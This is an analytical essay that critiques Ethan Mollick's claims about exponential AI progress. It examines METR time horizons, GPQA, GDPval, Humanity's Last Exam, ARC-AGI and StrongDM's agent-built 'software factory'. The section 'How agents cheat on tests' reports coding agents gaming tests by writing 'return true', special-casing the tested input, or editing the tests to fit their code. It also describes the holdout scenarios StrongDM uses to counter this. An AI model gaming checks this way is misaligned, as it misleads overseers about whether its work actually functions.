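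A handful of tasks can change the result a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the small number of tasks, since Opus 4.6 is very good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of the public ones.

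The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the readings of the best models. A rough correction would lower those readings by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything between no change and a 60% cut.

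Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer task sets succeeded, and METR calculates task times from the successes alone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. METR is also more confident in the slope than in any single point, because unusually easy tasks raise all models' horizons together. Neither argument rules out an error in the slope when the tasks change partway through, as they did in January.

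The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. They are mostly software tasks, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

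METR's human testers are also newcomers to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. If the same ratio held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an experienced member of the team between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. A firm that gives an agent work its own staff know well may therefore save much less time than readers of the graph might expect.

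METR accepts most of this. In January 2026, Kwa published a reply to misreadings of the graph, which METR lists as "Clarifying limitations of time horizon". On the page with the graph, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, though it has found similar exponential trends in other fields. METR answers the objection that progress must eventually level off by saying that it has seen no slowdown and that, until one appears, small changes in the data would greatly change any estimate of the ceiling.

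Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with what AI does inside the companies that build it. At 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Those estimates convert scores on a separate index of AI ability into METR hours, so the comparison is weak evidence against METR's actual measurements. It is a much stronger reason not to extend the trend line and treat the result as a measure of real research work.

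### New tasks after the old ones ran out

By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mollick's 17 hours is just above that limit, so the last of his eight doublings is the least certain.

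METR published an update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, which they describe in the full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some AI abilities are still improving exponentially.

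That finding supports Mollick's expectation that AI would keep improving, at least on work that a computer can check. But the tasks have changed, as they did in January, so new results are hard to compare with old ones, such as the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called that much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She added that her colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure such a long horizon.

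METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is harder when nobody can quickly check whether an idea is good. A long time horizon on checkable work is therefore little assurance that an agent will do well at a task such as choosing what to research next.

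### The UK institute, Epoch and "17 weeks of work"

In June, Mollick also cited the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that, like METR, expresses AI ability in human working time. It estimates how many hours of a programmer's work AI can do from a single prompt. He wrote that results from the institute, METR and GDPval (a test of professional work) were all increasing "at a better than exponential rate". For a time horizon, that means the doubling time is shrinking. METR's January figures support this, with a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK institute's estimates make it less likely that the rise is a quirk of METR's task set, but they also emphasize programming, so they do little to answer the doubts about other kinds of work.

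Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested a much larger job. By Mollick's account, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. The tokens cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human work is 80 to 680 hours, so the AI cost between 37 cents and about three dollars for each hour of human work it replaced.

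Epoch's result differs from a METR time horizon because it describes one completed project rather than success across many tasks. Mollick added that AI systems cannot pass every test of this kind. Building a defined software package may also suit agents especially well. Cotra wrote in March that agents already seemed to have horizons of over a hundred hours, far above their measured horizons, on some extremely well-specified software projects, such as a compiler.

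Very long projects may also be easier than their length suggests. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide between people because each step depends on the last, but a month's work usually splits into pieces. For this reason, METR won't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks a few weeks long. If so, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding more of it than the written plans contain.

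In October, after reporting that METR's benchmark had reached its limit at 17 hours, Mollick wrote that "other studies suggest that number might be 17 weeks of work, or more." He did not name the studies, but the figure very probably comes from Epoch's estimate of two to 17 weeks for one well-specified project, which he had reported four months earlier. His sentence leaves out the lower estimate and treats one successful project as if it were a 50% time horizon. Going from 17 hours to 17 forty-hour weeks would take more than five doublings, or nearly 16 months even at 89 days each, the fastest pace in METR's January update.

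## The otter pictures and four other tests of ability

Mollick's essay shows pictures of otters before any graphs. A few years ago he was on a plane with his teenage daughter, trying out an AI image generator while the wifi kept failing. Otters were her favourite animal, so he typed "otter on a plane using wifi". The results went viral, and he has given the same prompt to new image models ever since.

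*The recent history of AI in 32 otters* (Mollick, 2025) arranges the pictures by year. At the start of 2022, the image generator Midjourney produced melted fur. By the end of that year it could make a visible otter, with too many fingers and a strange keyboard. The 2023 otter looked like a photograph, though the keyboard and the plane's windows were still wrong, and by 2025 Mollick had no faults to list. For the March 2026 essay he switched to video and asked a model from ByteDance, the maker of TikTok, for a documentary on what otters think of his test, and he noticed one mispronounced word in the first result. In October Mollick announced that the otter test "has fallen".

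The series shows even someone who has never used an image generator that the technology improved a great deal in about four years. It can't show that the improvement was exponential, because nobody can say whether the 2024 otter is twice as good as the 2023 one or only slightly better. It also makes the models look more reliable than they are, since Mollick picked the best of the first four pictures each time. If a model draws a good otter 30% of the time, the best of four will be good 76% of the time. Picking the best of four is fine for someone who wants one nice picture, but the result is a poor guide to how often a single attempt will succeed.

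Picture generators also differ from the language models behind agents, and Mollick concedes that video models are not necessarily a guide to what agents can do. His 2025 post included a version better suited to language models, in which they had to draw the otter in TikZ, a programming language for scientific diagrams. Few people use TikZ for drawing, so a model has few examples to copy and must work out where each shape goes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew an imperfect otter and placed it on the plane's wing, a literal reading of "on a plane."

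People also tend to judge pictures by their polish. The Substack post *What's Wrong with This Picture?* repeats a later version of the test, which calls for a picture of otter scientists explaining Mollick's test at a whiteboard, beside a wall of photos of otters using laptops on planes. The most photorealistic of the four pictures it compares was one Mollick made with Gemini, but some of the otters held phones or tablets, and the drawings on the whiteboard didn't match their captions. Only the plainest picture, a cartoonish one from GPT-5.1 Instant, met every requirement. Three of the four AI models used as judges preferred a more polished picture that didn't.

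### GPQA: science questions that Google does not answer

Each of the essay's four other tests produces a score. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 448 multiple-choice questions on biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. For one question, the test-taker must identify which of four pitfalls in handling genetic data, such as mixing up two versions of a reference genome, are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%.

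Mollick compares the best AI's 94% with 34% for graduate students outside their field and "70% or so" inside it. The human figures are about right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives 34% for skilled non-experts, who spent over half an hour per question with full web access. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised a mistake.

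But these people answered the full set, while AI scores usually come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so experts would probably do better on it than on the full set, and non-experts worse. Mollick's 94% is very probably a Diamond score. If so, the AI's lead over specialists is smaller than the gap between his figures.

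A model that scores 94% misses about 12 of the 198 questions, and some of those misses may be errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a search for questions on which stronger models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. The search flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, including the one about genetic data. The key may still be right on these six, because the question writers designed the wrong options to look plausible. If it is wrong on all six, a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 96%.

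GPQA has so few questions that chance alone gives a score of 94% a margin of about three points either way, so a lead of one or two points means very little. A test in this state is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) proposes measuring saturation by comparing the spread of the top models' scores with the noise expected from a test of that size.

The test conditions can matter far more than that. *The Metanym Game* (2026) first gave models at most 2,048 tokens to reason and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, because 103 of its responses contained no readable answer. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered. The researchers then raised the limit and asked the unanswered questions again.

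GPQA has since received less attention. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it led with harder tests. In his October update on GPQA, Mollick reported that the price of a correct answer had fallen from 30 cents in AI usage to four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. That probably matters more than another point or two of accuracy to a firm deciding whether to run agents all day.

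### GDPval and the "top-performing humans"

OpenAI's GDPval is the closest of the four tests to ordinary office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with files, for a product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering design. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

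Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. They aren't told which is which, but they could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. An AI as good as the experts would score about 50%, or slightly more because ties count in its favour. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

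Mollick writes that the latest AIs "reach or exceed parity with top-performing humans 82% of the time". "Top-performing" is too strong. The experts needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and recognition, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't establish that they were the best in their fields. Mollick's earlier phrase in the same sentence, "experienced human performance", is accurate. The 82% includes ties, and two human graders agree with each other only 71% of the time. Even so, 82% is far above parity and a very large gain in about half a year.

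It is less clear how much of this work a firm could use. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the comparisons that GPT-5 lost. The experts rated the AI's work as bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and thought the AI had done better 23% of the time. If a newer model loses 18% of comparisons and its losses are similar, around one job in twenty would be unfit for use.

A manager still has to find that job. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review work that would take 404 minutes to do. Suppose an expert reviews the AI's first attempt and redoes the job if it isn't good enough. If 82% of attempts are accepted and GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes per task, the average job takes 186 minutes, so the work goes slightly more than twice as fast. A perfect model would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking.

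GDPval also leaves out much of a real job. Its tasks come with full instructions and don't require proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with coworkers. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Successful delegation therefore depends in large part on a good brief, and in GDPval a human expert has already written it.

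The published GDPval scores don't cover the newest models. OpenAI reported none when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval covers the wrong occupations, because its industries were selected by their share of the economy while the effects of AI are concentrated in a few fields. Their rival test, GDPx, drops government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. GDPx is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but a worse guide than GDPval to what AI can do for the average office.

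### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam from questions submitted by academic specialists. *SCOPE* (2025) describes it as 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on subjects from topology to linguistics, many with images or diagrams. One well-known example asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mollick gives no human score, and a fair one would be hard to define because nobody is trained in all these fields.

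The way the organisers chose questions made errors in the answer key likely. According to the reviewers' instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers discarded any short-answer question that a model got right, and reviewers didn't have to confirm an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. If models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

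Audits have found similar or higher error rates. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check the physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They threw out 86 of the 202 physics questions as flawed. Without them, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, rose from 41% to 65%.

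Almost all of that rise comes from the smaller number of questions. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it. Because the physicists examined only questions that this model had failed, the audit could not lower its score by much. But they judged each question on its merits, and their finding that over two-fifths of the set was defective doesn't depend on any model's score.

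These faults mean Mollick's chart probably understated what AI could do in March 2026. Mollick gives no score for this exam in his text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% on physics only roughly indicates the level at about that time. By November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) was ranking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on a set called HLE-Diamond.

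### The unnamed puzzles

Mollick's fourth test measures "the ability of AI to solve puzzles", and he links to puzzles that readers can try. He doesn't name the test in the text, but it is very probably ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The current version in early March 2026 was ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, the second made from the first by an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Mollick doesn't give a score in the text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's result of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

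Later in March the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small game-like environments without instructions. A player has to experiment, infer the rules and choose what to do. Leading models at first scored under 1%. By September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%.

That result came from a special setup. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. On the foundation's standard setup, it scored 62.7%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, again as quoted by Mowshowitz. The adapter is a kind of harness, and the adapted setups scored about 37 and 30 points higher than the standard one. This supports the earlier point that better models were only part of what made agents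 useful. The higher scores are closer to what a customer would get from a well-built agent.

### What could be growing exponentially

Scores capped at 100% can't keep growing exponentially, so the error rate is a better measure near the top. Going from 70% to 94% on GPQA raises the score by about a third but cuts errors from 30% to 6%, a fivefold reduction.

Another option is to use the odds, the number of successes for each failure. At 70% the odds are 2.3 to 1, and at 94% they are 15.7 to 1. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling at a steady rate. If they do, their logarithm (the log-odds) rises in a straight line, and the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

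| Comparison | Score | Failures cut by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, human experts to best AI | 70% to 94% | 5 times | 6.7 |
| GPQA, GPT-4 to best AI | 39% to 94% | 10 times | 25 |
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 to best AI | 47.6% to 82% | 2.9 times | 5 |

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in late 2023. The rise to 94% by March 2026, roughly 28 months later, means the odds of a correct answer doubled about every six months. This is the most charitable reading of Mollick's "exponential", and a reasonable one. It also explains why a score can seem to stall while the odds keep growing at the same pace. Two more doublings would raise the GPQA score from 94% to about 97% and then 98.4%.

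Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, however. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved "roughly linearly" on GDPval. That is consistent with logistic growth, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, but it doesn't support the word "exponential".

Errors in an answer key distort results most when scores are near perfect. If 3% of GPQA's answers were wrong, the key could account for half of the best model's 6% error rate, and the true reduction from the experts' error rate might be closer to tenfold than fivefold. Leaked questions have the opposite effect, because they can inflate scores. The GPQA questions have been online for years, and OpenAI released 220 of the GDPval tasks in 2025. A model that saw them in training may be remembering rather than reasoning. The gains are so large that leaks are very unlikely to explain most of them, but the precise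 growth rate isn't very reliable.

### Easy questions that the best models still miss

A high average can hide failures on simple things. Mollick helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier" in a 2023 field experiment on knowledge workers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these simple failures. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

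The exam has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. The researchers, all at Google, kept an original only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Occasional errors lower this score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, four tries drawn from those six have only a one-in-three chance of all being correct.

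If errors struck at random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 60% of the time. The actual rate is 86%, so the failures cluster on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while making few errors on the other three. Clustering helps someone managing agents, who can learn to avoid a task that always fails. But a user could not have told from the question itself that models would fail it, since the other variants looked just as easy.

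About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on vision. People showed almost the reverse pattern and were worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right.

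The exam shows that the models have weak spots where a human manager wouldn't think to look. It doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. On the original questions, individual people scored 91%, below the best models' single-try scores, and Kelly and colleagues never tested whether people could get 16 right in a row. They also chose questions because AI had gotten them wrong, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

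### "Jagged AGI" and Auden's course

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes it to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. By that standard, he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", and says its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

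Mollick's hardest humanities test involved a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The course, "Fate and the Individual in European Literature", had 6,000 pages of reading and required students to memorise long poems. Much of the surviving evidence is scattered among student notes and Auden's letters. Mollick asked Claude to recreate the course in a fun and engaging way that taught people about poetry without punishing them.

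Claude built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list. The site included what Auden wrote on the blackboard and the records he played, and it annotated the poems with remarks from his published criticism. Other agents criticised the text and compared its claims with the sources. Mollick thinks the work would have taken people months. He found no major errors when he checked the site himself and with other AI systems.

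The problems were in what Claude chose to make. Its first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which was accurate, but Mollick told Claude it had created "a brutal slog". The next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, Claude wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about those poems. Claude noticed none of these problems itself, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

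Mollick wonders whether to blame the AI, his own instructions or a difference in taste. Taste could explain the bell-ringing game, but the other two failures are harder to excuse, since he had asked for fun from the start and a reconstruction of Auden's course should draw on Auden. The agents checked every fact but not whether the site did what the user wanted. Mollick had to supply that judgement, which fits his description of the conjurer. But he did so several times, and the exchange looks much like co-intelligence with longer gaps between prompts.

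Mowshowitz sees a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

Mollick's claim that simple errors no longer matter goes too far. Two weeks after his post, Kelly and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2 got 93% of their easy questions right on a single try but had a consistency score of only 74%. Refusals and cut-off answers explain about three points of the shortfall. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate", which measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, of 59%. Such errors may never show up in a website about poetry or a working computer program, but they could quickly affect a job that depends on reading photographs or recalling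 obscure facts.

Mollick also stopped one trial before Fable reached the hardest part, selling its product. He had told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. But because Fable never tried to sell the newsletter, the trial showed only that an agent can plan a business. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, called the trials a convincing demonstration. Downes had to rely on Mollick's account of them because he couldn't afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

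## StrongDM's software factory

Mollick's only detailed example of a firm rebuilding its work around agents is a team of three at StrongDM, a company whose software controls employees' access to databases, servers and applications. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), published on 6 February 2026, describes a "Software Factory" in which people supply specifications and AI agents write and test the code. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025, after newer models began to complete long coding jobs without accumulating errors. "Hands off!" turned out to be the most important line in the charter they wrote in their first hour.

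That grew into two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. By January 2026, Willison was seeing significant numbers of experienced developers adopt the first rule, but the second is far more unusual. Programmers normally read one another's changes before accepting them, and Willison asked how it could be sensible to skip that step when language models are so prone to mistakes no human would make.

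### How agents cheat on tests

The obvious substitute for reading code is testing it. McCarthy's team made little progress until it added tests, but the agents soon found shortcuts to pass them. One was to write "return true", which makes a piece of code give a positive result for any input.

Suppose an agent has to write code that decides who may open a file, and the test checks that a manager can open a sales report. Code that lets everybody open every file would pass. A second test, which checks that an intern is refused, would catch this, but the agent could then write code that refuses only that intern. If the agent can also edit the tests, it can change them to match whatever the code does.

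The team responded by judging the software from the outside, using what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do, from start to finish, and a language model evaluates whether the software did it. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't rewrite them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training to check whether it has learned anything general. Willison compares the method to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective.

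### From a specification to working software

Work begins with what StrongDM's *The Principles* calls a seed, which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. StrongDM's *Techniques* separates interactive work from fully specified work, and agents work alone only on the second kind. People may therefore still go back and forth with an AI while they decide what they want, so co-intelligence probably continues at the start of the process.

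Coding agents then write and run the software, while other agents act as users and work through the scenarios. The factory feeds a sample of the results back to the coding agents, which revise the code. This loop continues until the holdout scenarios pass "and stay passing".

The simulated users work with copies, built by the team, of services that StrongDM's software connects to, such as Okta, which manages employees' logins, and Slack, a workplace messaging app. Running thousands of tests an hour on the real services would exceed usage limits, cost money and look like an attack. The team calls its working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets the Digital Twin Universe. The copies also let the team rehearse failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

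Coding agents built the copies too. As Willison understood it, the team had an agent build each copy from the public documentation of the service's API, the interface through which other programs use it. Programmers usually connect to a service through ready-made code libraries, so Taylor checked each copy by requiring the most popular libraries to work with it exactly as they do with the original. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour. In a screenshot from November 2025, simulated new employees with Okta accounts introduce themselves one after another in the imitation Slack.

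This impressed Willison most when he visited in October 2025. The team was three months old and already had working demonstrations of its coding agent, half a dozen copied services and a swarm of simulated testers. McCarthy argues that engineers had always been able to build such copies but never proposed it because they knew their managers would refuse to pay. The copies are good evidence for Mollick's claim that agents make new ways of working possible, since the team could hardly have afforded to build them before.

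### What a satisfaction score measures

Much of the software the team builds itself contains AI and can behave differently each time it runs, so the team learns little from a single pass or fail. The team calculates "satisfaction", which McCarthy defines as the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. He gives no scores. The invented results below show how the calculation works for a product that manages access.

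| Scenario | Runs | Judged satisfactory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee is added to the right Slack channels | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Employee requests a document and gets it after approval | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Contractor's access ends on the agreed date | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Dismissed employee loses all access at once | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All scenarios | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The product gets a satisfaction score of 96.5% even though it leaves two in five dismissed employees with access they shouldn't have, because only one run in twenty tested that scenario. If each scenario counted equally, the score would be about 89%. The score therefore depends on which scenarios people choose and how they weight them, and situations nobody thought of don't affect it.

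The score also depends on how accurately the language model judges the runs. If it accepted every good run and half of the bad ones, a measured score of 96.5% would mean that only 93% of runs were satisfactory. The failure rate would then be 7%, twice the reported 3.5%.

Repeated use also weakens the holdout. Researchers ideally use a holdout set once, at the end, whereas the factory keeps revising the code until the scenarios pass. If each flawed version has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%. The rule that scenarios must stay passing protects well against this. If each version has to pass three times in a row, the chance falls to about 2%. But the rule doesn't help with a flaw that the scenarios never test, because code with such a flaw passes every time.

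Satisfaction is still a better measure than tests that an agent can rewrite. It estimates how often the software works in the situations the team has imagined, based on a language model's judgments of how the software behaves with copies of the real services. It can't establish that the software is safe in other situations.

### Where Mollick's version differs

Mollick describes the factory accurately in outline, but he turns one remark into a requirement. He writes that each engineer "is expected to spend" the equivalent of their salary on tokens, at least $1,000 a day. McCarthy tells people building their own factories that if they haven't spent at least $1,000 per engineer today, the factory "has room for improvement". He doesn't disclose what his team spent, and Mollick added the comparison with salaries.

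Mollick also writes that people review the finished product before it goes to customers. McCarthy's account doesn't include this step. It describes agents that "converge without human review", while people design the system and its scenarios. Mollick may mean that someone tries out the product without reading its code, which both rules would allow. But readers of his essay could easily assume a human check that McCarthy doesn't promise.

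McCarthy also does not report how much of StrongDM's software came from the factory. StrongDM's company blog calls the team an "AI Lab". The rules applied to a small group inside an established company, and there is no sign that the company's other programmers stopped reading code.

### The bill

Willison calculated that $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month for each engineer, assuming 20 working days. A team of three would spend $720,000 a year. After publishing his post, he added a section on the figure because he thought it deserved serious attention. If the methods cost that much, he wrote, they were "far less interesting" to him, because a firm would need a very profitable line of products to pay for them. He was doing his own experiments on a $200-a-month subscription, though without testers running around the clock.

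He also questions whether a firm that paid to develop a new feature can keep its advantage for long if a competitor's agents can copy the feature in a few hours. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, offers some reassurance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in November, Stenberg discusses agents that converted curl's 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 lines of Rust, another programming language. During the roughly three weeks this took, the curl project fixed just over 200 bugs, and the new versions had none of those fixes. Agents can copy a program as it is today, but somebody has to keep paying to update the copy, and this also applies to StrongDM's copies of Slack and Okta.

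McCarthy has a more optimistic view of the spending. Heavybit's *Validation, Digital Clones & The Case for Rapid Fire Bets*, the page for a talk he gave, describes software development as a way of allocating capital, in which agents try many ideas in simulation and the firm backs the ones that work. This makes sense if a few successes pay for the failures, but McCarthy's February account gives no revenue or savings figures to compare with the spending on tokens. Cheaper tokens would save money for a firm that wants a fixed amount of work done, but a firm that follows McCarthy's yardstick would buy more tokens instead, because the yardstick is a spending target.

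### Shapiro's scale and the dark factory

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro places this way of working at the top of a scale he published in January 2026. In *The Five Levels*, he writes that he watched dozens of companies try to use AI to write code, and that their progress reminded him of the levels of driving automation that the US road safety agency set out in 2013. The scale has six levels because it starts at zero. In a short post about Shapiro's article, also called *The Five Levels*, Willison (2026) summarises them as follows.

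| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, accepting or pasting in AI suggestions |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the AI and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Manages specifications and plans while agents do the work |
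| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and gets software back |

The last name comes from factories where robots work with the lights off because they don't need to see. Shapiro calls level 5 "a black box that turns specs into software", and says he knows a handful of teams doing it, all with fewer than five people. StrongDM's second rule puts its team at that level. Unlike passengers in a self-driving car, the people on the team still have a job, which Willison described as finding ways for agents to work better and demonstrating that the software is sound. Some had more than 20 years' experience with systems that must not fail, so their results may not carry over to a team without that experience.

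Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, treats level 5 as a choice, although the scale can suggest that every company is on its way there. What he calls a light factory keeps people in the loop, which slows the work but adds judgement, while a dark one lets agents plan, build and release software that nobody really reads. He traces the term "software factory" to a 1968 paper by Bob Bemer, so the hope of producing software on an assembly line is much older than AI agents.

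### Security and legal responsibility

StrongDM used its experiment to build security software, which Willison called "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed AI code. A satisfaction score is poorly suited to measuring security because it averages over what ordinary users do, while an attacker looks for the one sequence of actions that the scenarios left out. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and that calculation assumes that real use resembles the test runs, while an attacker deliberately departs from them.

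Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, published the same month as McCarthy's account, objects to AI judging AI. Testing works partly because the tester makes different mistakes from the builder. If a builder overlooks 10% of possible faults and an independent tester also overlooks 10%, only about 1% get past both. If they overlook the same faults, all 10% get through. For models trained on similar data, the figure will be somewhere in between. A judge from a different AI company would probably help, and the scenarios people devise do help, but running the same judge more times would not.

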